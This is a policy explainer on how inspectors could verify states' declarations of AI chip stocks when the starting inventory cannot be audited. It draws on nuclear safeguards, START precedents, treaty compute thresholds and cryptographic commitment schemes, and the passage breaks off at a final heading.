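# Verifying declarations of AI chips and compute when the starting stock cannot be audited

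## What a stock declaration claims, and what an unaudited start leaves open

A stock declaration is a party's own list of the AI chips it holds, where they are and who owns them. An international agreement that limited or tracked AI computing power would probably begin with a declaration from each party, because inspectors need a starting list to notice when chips have moved.

Suppose a state declares 500,000 AI chips on the day an agreement takes effect. Over the following year, inspectors visit every address on the list, read the serial numbers and find all 500,000. They now know that the entries on the list were accurate, but the state may own another 60,000 chips in a building it never declared, and these visits would not have revealed them. How much can inspectors establish later if nobody could confirm on the first day that the list was complete?

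No treaty requires any state to declare its AI chips. The issue matters in late 2026 because some politicians want AI development to slow or stop, which would be hard to check without knowing who has the chips, and because the United States and China have begun to talk. In November the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, while President Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The talks have produced little that relates to chips. A first round in September, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, ended with a plan for a channel to report serious AI incidents and a date of 27 November for the next round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account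 linked to China's state broadcaster, expected that round to cover risk grading, incident reporting and the inclusion of more countries, but did not list chip stocks, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the summit includes that understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

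### What goes on the list

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models. Which chips count depends on the definition chosen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adopts the criteria of US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density or its marketing for data-centre use. Changing the threshold can change the number of chips a state has to declare, even if its stock stays the same.

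Data centres are buildings, or parts of buildings, that mainly house computer systems. Tens of thousands exist worldwide, and Scher and Thiergart think only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. If some newer chip did the work of two H100s, a state with 250,000 of them would hold 500,000 H100-equivalents. A usable declaration needs both the physical chip count and the H100-equivalent total, because inspectors can only count chips, while the other parties to an agreement mostly care about capacity. A state that wanted to hide capacity would do best to leave its fastest chips off the list.

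### Correctness and completeness

A state that submits a declaration claims both correctness and completeness. Correctness means that what it declared is true, so the chips exist at the stated places and under the stated owners. Completeness means that it left out nothing it should have declared.

Inspectors can test correctness by checking a random sample of entries on the list against the chips in the buildings. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling the list cannot test completeness, because undeclared chips have no entries. Even a check of all 500,000 entries would include none of the 60,000 hidden chips. To test completeness, inspectors have to start with other evidence, such as a factory's shipping records or an unexplained load on the power grid, and check whether the list accounts for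 it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, make much the same division. They separate checking *declared* (self-reported) uses of compute from checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second task has two parts: accounting for the use of known AI data centres, and verifying that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. That last part is a check of completeness. Three of their six proposed layers of verification rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, national intelligence). They say all three can help with every part of the problem, including hidden chips, but that their effectiveness is unclear; for whistleblowing, it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. The other layers use security features inside chips, or taps and sensors attached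 to them. However informative a sensor is about the chip beside it, it provides no information about a chip that nobody suspects exists.

Two kinds of cheating correspond to the two claims. Diversion means removing declared chips from the place or use that the agreement assigns to them. Undeclared stock means chips that a party held on the starting date and never declared. Both hide chips, but a diverted chip still has an entry in the declaration, and inspectors who check that entry will find an empty slot.

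The same asymmetry affects the running account. The book inventory, which is the stock that should be present, equals the starting inventory plus recorded additions minus recorded removals. If the state that declared 500,000 chips buys 40,000 and scraps 10,000, its book inventory is 530,000. If inspectors find only 525,000, the state must explain the missing 5,000. But its 60,000 undeclared chips were never in the books and are not in the halls that inspectors visit, so they cause no shortfall this year or in any later year.

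Inspectors would also want to avoid recounting everything on each visit. To do that, they rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record, kept by seals, cameras or repeated checks, that an item they have already verified has not moved or changed. Even a perfect record preserves only what they knew when it began, and if the record breaks, as it has for nuclear inspectors in Iran, they have to verify again.

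### Locate once, then monitor

Scher and Thiergart describe what has become the standard design. Verifiers locate the AI chips at some initial time, either through self-reports and physical inspection or by monitoring the plants that make them, and then keep the chips under watch. The two authors ask how the United States and China could check on each other, assuming an adversary state prepared to spend billions of dollars on evading the rules.

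In their low-tech version, countries report which of their data centres house AI chips, identify and count the chips, and enter them in a registry that lists each chip's identity, owner and location. Owners update the registry at each transfer. Inspectors visit the reported sites and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. If routine visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used, cameras and perimeter controls cover the time between visits. Moving the chips into a small number of buildings would make all this easier, and their owners could keep legal title to them. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced the study. MIRI's *Summary* of it compares the inspections to those under the START nuclear weapons treaty and says they could begin almost immediately with current technology. The obstacle is political,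 because inspectors need permission to enter the sites.

In the high-tech version, each chip helps verify its own location by exchanging signed messages with servers at known places. The delay in its replies limits how far it can be from each server. This works only if the private key inside the chip stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can use another machine to impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect their keys against a capable state, and they estimate that new chips with better security are at least two years away.

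Both versions offer a reasonable way to monitor a chip once someone has found it. Finding it is harder, and how much harder depends on when it was made. New chips are manageable because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the cutting-edge ones, and monitors stationed there could follow each chip from the production line to its data centre. Chips already in use have left those facilities. Scher and Thiergart put their number in the millions and know of no central tracking, only public estimates that are "often very uncertain". They believe that with political will, suitable laws and help from the few companies that make the chips, governments could locate "a significant fraction" of the existing stock, though well short of all of it.

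Security hardware added to existing chips can keep track of chips that have already been located, but it cannot reveal undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart discuss fitting existing chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, one form of what they call a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee. They allow one to two years for development and about another year for production and fitting. A technician needs physical access to a chip to fit the device, so someone must find the chip first. They acknowledge that finding old chips through self-reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers is likely to be less reliable than controlling new ones at the factory.

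Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on inspectors' searches for secret data centres as a substitute for the starting list. Chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. They mention that a group of 5,000 chips might contribute to a large run alongside similar groups. The hypothetical 60,000 chips would fit into twelve sites of that size.

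An error in the starting list also carries over into later checks on what the chips are doing. A data centre can show that it has not taken part in a forbidden training run by accounting for its chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) until too few remain unexplained for a violation. The 500,000 declared chips supply 360 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The state could explain all of these to the inspectors' satisfaction and still have 43 million chip-hours a month available on the chips it left out. Scher and Thiergart say that governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if *nearly all* AI chips are accounted for and verifiably doing something else. Somebody has to decide what share counts as nearly all, and then show that the stock meets that standard.

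A hidden stock of old chips would matter less with each generation once newly made chips displace existing ones as a large share of all compute, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take more than a year. This works only if all the new chips are under control, and it helps little in the first years of an agreement, when a party that had prepared to cheat would have the most to gain. Hiding chips at the start is also easy, because those who know about them only have to leave them off the declaration and stay silent. Diverting chips later, under camera surveillance, takes planning and may fail.

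### How a start comes to be unaudited

A state may hand over a list but admit no inspectors, or admit them to only some sites, and then even the correctness of the list is uncertain. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation others may presume a substantive violation from a failure to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make the failure itself a violation. To judge the size of the stock, though, outsiders have to rely on estimates from chip production, sales and trade, searches from a distance, and timed replies from any chips that can give them. They can also write rules that depend less on the starting figure. If the state admits inspectors two years later, they can count what is there on that day, but they need records of everything that came and went in between to work out the starting stock.

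In other cases inspectors can count whatever the state shows them but cannot show that it is everything. This is likely to be the usual situation under a chip agreement, even when the state acts in good faith, because a government that has not tracked chips centrally may not know what its own companies and universities have bought. Inspectors can then compare the declaration with sources that the state did not write. Analysts can compare the declared total with the number of chips that manufacturers made and sellers shipped. Search teams and informants can look for sites missing from the list, and inspectors can test whether the state's account of its past is consistent, as nuclear inspectors have done with starting inventories years later. Each check that supports the declaration makes a large hidden stock less likely, but how large a stock could still go undetected depends on how good the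 outside figures are.

Lost records are a separate problem, because even full access and goodwill may not solve it. A reseller might close and its ledgers be lost, or a company might scrap old servers without recording which chips were inside. An honest state then cannot prove what happened to the missing chips, and a dishonest one can offer the same explanation. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the account from the surviving chips and from copies of the records held by others, such as the manufacturer, the shipper or the customs office. Where no copy exists, they can only estimate a range for the number of chips, and someone must judge what an unexplained gap within that range means.

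The failures can occur together, but only some can be fixed later. A state that refuses access in the first year can grant it in the third, but a sales ledger destroyed without a second copy cannot be recovered. Negotiators who cannot secure access for inspectors at the start should therefore still press for a commitment to preserve purchase, transfer and disposal records.

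## Setting the tolerance and drawing up the declaration

Before any government declares its chips, the parties to an agreement must decide how large an omission they can tolerate. No list of several hundred thousand chips will be exact, and inspectors who pursued 50 missing chips as hard as 50,000 would soon run out of staff. Nuclear inspectors have used fixed figures for this since at least 1980. Chip negotiators could do the same, although computing capacity behaves differently from plutonium.

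### The nuclear yardstick

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, plans its work around a *significant quantity*. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. These figures allow for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

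Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must notice a loss. The IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts if it already had the factories and had rehearsed the process. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The time inspectors have to notice a step towards a weapon, called the detection time, should roughly match the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Inspectors may accept a longer detection time in a state where they have concluded that no undeclared material exists.

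People often mistake the significant quantity for the least material that makes a bomb, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore also explains that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among its members.

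A chip agreement would face the same pressure. If the parties lowered the share of false entries they could tolerate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, inspectors would have to sample about 600 entries instead of 300 to be equally sure of finding a false one.

### From kilograms to chip-hours

Most draft AI agreements limit training runs, the long calculations that produce a new AI model, and they measure a run by its number of arithmetic operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Training rarely keeps a chip fully busy, so 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable working assumption. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would then deliver:

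100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

At that rate the stock reaches 10^24 operations in 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. It reaches 10^27 in about 290 days.

Published proposals cover this whole range. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty that would ban runs above 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with three other proposals from 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) sets the ban at 10^25, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) both set it at 10^27. The last two columns below give the number of hidden H100s that would reach each limit in a set time.

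| Ban on runs above | Proposal | Time for 100,000 H100s | H100s needed in 90 days | H100s needed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 7 hours | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3 days | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290 days | 320,000 | 80,000 |

Those two columns are compute's nearest equivalent to a significant quantity. They need a time period attached because a hidden chip, unlike eight kilograms of plutonium in a vault, adds to its total every hour by performing more operations. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 690,000 H100-hours, which a cheat can supply with many chips for a day or a few chips for a year.

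If inspectors could establish the size of a 500,000-chip stock to within 1 per cent, which would be a very good result, 5,000 chips would still be in doubt. Those chips would need nearly 16 years to reach 10^27 operations, so the inventory would be ample for a limit at that level. But they could reach 10^25 in 58 days and 10^24 in 6 days, which makes the same inventory nearly useless for a 10^24 limit. The 60,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example would need 16 months for 10^27 and 12 hours for 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner works at hiding them. Inspectors would have more than nine months to find a site with 100,000 under a 10^27 limit, but less than a working day under a 10^24 limit.

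Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Their limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A low limit leaves more margin for error about the technology, but it requires a nearly complete starting list. Raising the limit would make it easier to police but would allow training that they consider too risky. If negotiators set a limit without asking how well anyone can know the starting stock, they may agree to a rule that nobody can verify.

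The tolerances are also less certain than the table suggests. Scher and colleagues assume that chips calculate with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as the table assumes, so 100,000 of them reach 10^24 operations in under three hours. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If the parties lowered a 10^27 limit to keep pace, the one-year tolerance would shrink from 80,000 chips to under 9,000 in two years. Hidden chips scattered over many sites are harder to use together, though, so a cheat might need more of them. None of these figures apply to chips that only run already trained models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models was not obviously a serious danger, but that an agreement would need further controls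 once models made it one.

### What each entry has to record

The first item to declare is the chip's model, which inspectors need to convert a count of chips into H100-equivalents. Declaring the model also guards against substitution. The IAEA's glossary lists ways of concealing a theft of nuclear material, including replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. A state could likewise fill a rack with older chips, or move one set of chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors.

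Listing a serial number for each chip makes borrowing harder, since the same chip should not appear under two entries. Labels are easy to copy, so a stronger register would also tie each entry to the chip's private key, if it has one that inspectors can trust.

Each entry should also give the chips' owner and exact location, down to the hall and rack. Many firms keep their chips in rented space, so the owner and the site's operator are often different companies. If the declaration names only the operator, inspectors cannot compare it with the sales records for the company that bought the chips.

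The declaration should cover idle chips as carefully as running ones. Spares in a warehouse draw no power and give off no heat, so a search from a distance is unlikely to find them. An owner can also remove a chip from the count by reporting it as broken, and then repair it. Scher and colleagues would count broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until an international body had certified their destruction.

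Chips in transit on the starting date can be missing from both the sender's and the receiver's lists, or appear on both. A simple rule would keep each chip on the sender's list until the receiver signs for it.

If a Chinese company rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia, Malaysia has the hardware while the Chinese company has the computing capacity. The draft treaty makes each party responsible for chips within its jurisdiction, so Malaysia would declare them. If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, nobody would declare them. The parties could address this by having the host list the chips and the renter list the lease, with a cross-reference so that the chips are not counted twice.

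### Registering chips and moving them

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed registration rules so far, though no government has adopted them. Their unit is the *covered chip cluster*, a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work on the same jobs over a network. Three ordinary servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would exceed the limit.

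Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find its clusters, bring them into declared and monitored facilities, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Parties would update it at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the system.

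Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips into a shared facility. In an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues expect the work to reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Every owner of a covered cluster should have reported it by then, but the authorities would have until the second year to track down clusters between 16 and 100. Scher and colleagues admit that a slower, staged start would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

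The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s are estimated to take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so few individuals would own that many.

A party may lawfully leave any set of chips at or below the threshold off the register of clusters, so the register may not cover all of a country's chips. The 60,000 chips in the example would fit into 3,750 lots of 16. The draft forbids owners to split up a cluster to escape registration, but inspectors who found one such lot would struggle to show that it had belonged to a larger group. Analysts also cannot subtract the registered chips from the number sold and call the remainder hidden. They first have to estimate how many chips are in small lots, and Scher and colleagues say only that they "do not expect all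 that many".

The burden would fall mostly on small owners. A university laboratory with 24 H100s would have to report them, probably send them to another building, and give two weeks' notice before moving them again. It could not scrap a failed chip without supervision or sell its parts without permission. The laboratory would keep legal title and could use the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider remote use too onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. That argument is weaker for a hospital or a defence contractor that bought its own machines to keep its data in the building. The draft's appendix suggests that governments might buy chips outright, subsidise electricity in the shared facilities, and pay a reduced price for broken chips. In the United States, a government that seized chips for public use would owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

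Spending money here also improves the information owners provide. An owner who expects to lose a $500,000 asset has a reason not to report it, and a few thousand such owners could cause a large undercount in a declaration that their government made in good faith.

### How nuclear treaties opened their books

The nuclear model for a first declaration is INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It is the template for the agency's agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Under it, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Applied to chips, that wording would cover those a state controls abroad, which the draft chip treaty's wording may not. The state then sends an initial report of its material, which the IAEA may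 send inspectors to verify, and later reports record changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, likewise has separate rules for the initial inventory report and later accounting reports.

The same template gives the IAEA a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of this material, including any that the state did not report. That right was not enough for the agency to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1993, more than twenty years after publishing the template, it began a programme to improve its ability to do so. The programme led to a further agreement with wider powers, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

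The Soviet–American START treaty, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, is a precedent between rivals. The two sides exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases, including site coordinates and plans. The US State Department's *Annex J to the MOU START Treaty* set a first deadline for site diagrams 30 days after signature, long before the treaty took effect. Between 45 and 165 days after it took effect, each side carried out baseline inspections of the other's declared sites to check that the data were correct. The treaty provided separate suspect-site inspections for places where a side might be hiding something.

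Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011. The parties had to exchange databases within 45 days and could begin inspections after 60, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. They held no special baseline inspections because the United States already had baseline data from inspections between 1994 and 2009, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes. A first chip agreement would have no such data to draw on, and it would cover smaller objects. Both treaties centred on missiles and bombers, which satellites can detect. START credited each missile with a set number of warheads, while New START counted the warheads mounted on deployed missiles. Neither tracked every warhead in the stockpile, and a chip is easier to move and hide than a warhead.

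The START sequence is still worth copying. If the parties exchange site plans at signature and inspect soon after the treaty takes effect, a state has less time to rearrange its stock to match the list.

### Declaring too little, or too much

Some omissions from a declaration would be honest mistakes, but a state also has reasons to leave chips out deliberately. It may want a reserve in case the agreement collapses, or it may not want foreigners near a military laboratory. It may also hold chips it cannot admit to having. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and a full declaration would expose the buyers and perhaps their suppliers.

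Over-declaring can also benefit a state, though less obviously. If the agreement set each party's future allowance as a share of its starting stock, a state would gain by inflating that stock. It could list 20,000 chips that do not exist and later claim to scrap them to meet a reduction target. It could also use the false entries to pass off smuggled chips as ones it had already declared. Private owners would have a similar incentive to over-declare if they were compensated for each chip. Some over-counting will be honest, particularly of leased chips and chips in transit. Serial numbers and a prompt physical check catch most over-counting, deliberate or not, because the declarer has to produce any listed chip an inspector asks to see. Under-declaring remains the greater danger because inspectors cannot ask to see a chip that nobody listed.

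One reason to let a party correct its list without penalty for, say, the first six months is that the first lists will be poor. A government that discovers 3,000 chips at a university in the second month needs a reason to report them. If every correction is treated as an admission of a violation, officials will be tempted to hide the discovery, turning a small mistake into deliberate concealment. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have amended their declarations years after filing them, so negotiators should expect late additions whether or not the rules provide for them.

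The argument against a correction period is that a cheat can use it to learn what the other side knows. It could declare 500,000 chips, watch which sites attract questions, and correct the list only where discovery looks likely, so it would risk nothing by hiding the rest. A long correction period would also delay the date when anyone could treat the starting inventory as settled.

A short amnesty with conditions seems better than none. It could cover only chips that a party reports before anyone asks about them, and it could require the party to supply purchase records and admit inspectors to the site. The terms could also require that every version of the list be kept, because the pattern of corrections is evidence of whether omissions were deliberate. For example, three small additions from universities would suggest poor record-keeping, while an addition of 40,000 chips at a military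 site a week after a satellite passed over would suggest deliberate concealment.

### Committing to a list without handing it over

A state may refuse to declare anything at the start because a complete list of its data centres is also a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses this problem in the case of North Korea, which did not want to give the United States a map of its nuclear sites before negotiations had produced anything. In the paper's scheme, a state commits to a full declaration on the first day and reveals it piece by piece.

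The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find two different texts that give the same string.

The state divides its map into a grid. For North Korea, squares of one minute of latitude and longitude, roughly a mile across, give 151,200 grid points. The state writes an entry for every point, whether it has a site there or not, and hashes each entry. Each entry includes a long random number so that an outsider can't hash a guess such as "no site here" and look for a match. Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the entry after receiving that number.

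Next, the state joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one string remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last string its root. The state publishes only the root. Changing a single digit in any entry would change the root, so the state has committed to its whole declaration without revealing any of it.

When a site is due for inspection, the state hands over the site's entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, 18 of them in the North Korean example. The inspectors use these to recalculate the root. If the result matches the published root, the entry was in the original declaration, and the inspectors have learned nothing about any other square. An entry can also have layers, so that the state reveals the type of facility first and the number of items only before a visit.

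For chips, the scheme would need a finer grid or several sites per entry, since one square mile of a city can contain many data centres. The parties would also have to agree on a hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two, one trusted by each side, so that the result is secure as long as either function is.

The root proves what the state claimed and when, but not that the claim was true. A state with 60,000 chips in an undeclared building could enter "no site" for that square, and its root would look like any other. The escrow helps only once someone suspects the building. Inspectors can then send the coordinates and ask the state to open the entry. If the building is on the list, they can inspect it in due course, and if it is not, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection. The state cannot claim afterwards that it had declared the site all along, or quietly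 add the site once it learns that others have found it. A correction would need a second root with a later date, which would make an amnesty harder to abuse.

The order in which a state opens its entries also affects how much inspectors learn. They gain more confidence if they choose squares at random, but Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea would prefer to begin with sites others already know about. Inspectors could find a hundred such entries accurate and still learn little about the rest.

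A sealed list also hides the total, so nobody can compare that total with production figures or the agreed tolerance. The state could publish the total and keep the locations sealed, but others would want evidence that the entries add up to it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that hidden data satisfy a rule without disclosing the data, might provide this evidence. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) uses them in a design for tracking individual warheads. Each change in a warhead's location or status adds a commitment to that warhead's chain and a proof that the change obeys the treaty. A team demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

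Perry makes clear that such a system depends on accurate underlying records. The United States and Russia already keep national databases of their warheads, and each has strong reasons of its own to keep them accurate, since an error could mean a lost weapon. No government is known to have a comparable database of AI chips. A state that committed to a chip list tomorrow would be committing to its best guess, or to whatever its companies chose to report. Putting purchase invoices, customs entries and disposal records under the same root would therefore help, because inspectors who gained access years later could test the list against records that the state had fixed before it knew what they would ask.

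## What a balanced account proves, and what it cannot

Once a state has declared its chips, inspectors can compare its book inventory with what they find in the buildings. Nuclear inspectors close their books in the same way and call any difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

The first three terms make up the book inventory, and the ending inventory is what the inspectors physically find. If MUF is positive, something is missing, and if it is negative, the inspectors have found more than the books record.

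At a nuclear plant, the starting inventory is the mass of uranium or plutonium at the last stocktaking. Additions include deliveries and, in a reactor, the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Removals include shipments, waste and small losses to radioactive decay.

Chips are simpler to account for because they neither multiply nor decay. A country's additions are the chips it imports or makes, and its removals are the chips it exports or destroys. A sale between two owners in the same country leaves the national total unchanged, but the seller should record a removal and the buyer an addition. These entries can add up quickly. Singaporean prosecutors say two companies bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.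 Under a chip agreement, inspectors would look for a matching pair of entries for each transaction.

### Why the hidden stock drops out

Suppose the state that declared 500,000 chips receives 120,000 more in the first year, ships 20,000 abroad and retires 15,000. Its book inventory is then:

500,000 + 120,000 − 20,000 − 15,000 = 585,000

Inspectors find 585,000 chips, so MUF is zero.

Now suppose the state also had *h* chips on the first day that it never declared, and that it has kept them in a building the inspectors do not know about. It really began the year with 500,000 + h chips and ended it with 585,000 + h. The extra chips are in neither the books nor the inspectors' count. Even an accountant who somehow knew the true figures would get a balance of zero, because the h at the start cancels the h at the end:

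(500,000 + h) + 120,000 − 20,000 − 15,000 − (585,000 + h) = 0

MUF is therefore zero whether h is nothing, 60,000 or two million.

If an account would balance whatever the size of the hidden stock, the balance cannot help anyone estimate that size. An analyst who put the chance of 60,000 hidden chips at one in four before the count should keep that estimate afterwards, even after ten years of perfect balances. Balanced accounts may suggest an honest government, but a government hiding 60,000 chips also has good reason to keep the rest of its accounts in order.

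A careful cheat would keep hidden chips apart from the declared stock, but they can affect the balance if their owner brings them into a declared hall. If inspectors then found 585,400 chips, the MUF would be −400, and the state would have to say whether it had forgotten to record a delivery or had owned the extra chips all along.

The balance does test for diversion, since chips taken from the declared halls leave a shortfall unless someone covers the loss. That makes the hidden stock hard to enlarge:

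h next year = h this year + unrecorded additions + undetected diversions − failures

If the agreement controls all new supply and every diversion shows up in the accounts, h can no longer grow, and it shrinks as chips fail. At a failure rate of, say, 5 per cent a year, 60,000 hidden chips would become about 46,000 after five years. But this requires very good control of new supply. If the state received 122,500 chips and recorded 120,000, it could add the other 2,500 to its hidden stock and MUF would still be zero.

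### Counting items and measuring bulk

Chips are separate objects, so inspectors can count them. Some nuclear material also comes as items, such as fuel assemblies, but much of it is bulk material (powder, gas or solution), which operators have to weigh and sample. A bulk plant's MUF is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and tanks. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured the flow to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms would be in doubt, which is ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Inspectors have to ask whether the MUF is larger than measurement error would explain, and a thief could try to stay below that level by taking small amounts over time.

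A chip account has no measurement error of this kind, so a state that is 40 chips short cannot use it to explain the shortfall. Honest mistakes are clerical, such as a delivery entered twice, a mistyped serial number, or a crate missed because it was on a lorry on the day of the count. In principle, someone can trace each of these mistakes to particular chips.

Counting items also lets inspectors check chips individually instead of only comparing totals, which can balance when two false figures cancel. If the state diverted 3,000 declared chips and replaced them with 3,000 from a delivery it never recorded, inspectors would still count 585,000. If every chip had a recorded identity, they could check each entry and would find 3,000 listed chips missing and 3,000 unlisted chips in their place.

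They would also need a separate account for each model, since swapping new chips for old ones leaves the total unchanged.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as one item. A standard Nvidia GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 other processors, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A customs form might record it as one rack and a chip registry as 72 chips. If the books and the physical count use different units, somebody has to convert between them, and a wrong assumption about what was in each box can create a gap or hide one.

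### False entries that still balance

The account catches diversion only if its terms are true, and a state can falsify several of them without leaving a shortfall.

False retirement is probably the most serious of these tricks because it turns declared chips into undeclared ones. Suppose 5,000 of the 15,000 chips the state reported as retired still work, and the state has moved them to its hidden building. The book inventory falls by the full 15,000, the inspectors find the expected 585,000, and MUF is zero, even though the hidden stock has grown by 5,000.

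Inspectors can prevent this by watching the destruction. They should read each chip's identity first, because the circuit boards being shredded could contain older chips from another building. Scher and colleagues' rule that a retired chip counts as working until an international body certifies its destruction has the same purpose. Inspectors would not need to attend every time a chip failed, because the owner could keep dead chips under seal and hand them over in batches. If 15,000 chips failed a year, each quarterly batch would contain about 3,750.

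Exports need a similar check. The 20,000 chips that the state shipped abroad should appear as additions in another country's books, and inspectors there should be able to find them. If that country is outside the agreement, the export entry is little better as evidence than a record of scrapping that no inspector witnessed.

An owner could also leave empty casings in the racks, since a server without its chips can look much like a full one from the aisle. The IAEA separates gross defects, where all or most of the material in an item is missing, from partial defects, where some of it remains. A walk past the racks may reveal an empty slot, but three chips missing from an eight-chip server would probably escape notice. Inspectors would have to open some servers or time them on a set calculation, which takes longer with five working chips than with eight. Spares still in their packaging cannot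 run anything, so inspectors would need to open a random selection of boxes and try the chips in a test machine.

An owner could swap labels to fill an empty slot with an undeclared chip. To check for this, inspectors should read the identity from the chip itself, not from a sticker. They should use their own equipment, because software on the owner's server could report any number the owner liked.

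Finally, a state can hide missing chips by presenting the same chips at two sites. Suppose site A should hold 40,000 chips and site B 30,000, but the state has diverted 5,000 from B. Inspectors count A on Monday, lorries carry 5,000 chips from A to B on Tuesday, and the count at B on Wednesday comes out right. Inspectors can prevent this by counting both sites at the same time. If there are too few inspectors, they can seal site A after the first count or forbid all chip movements until they have finished the second. Reading chip identities at B would also expose the borrowed chips, unless the state could fake the identities.

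### How many chips to check

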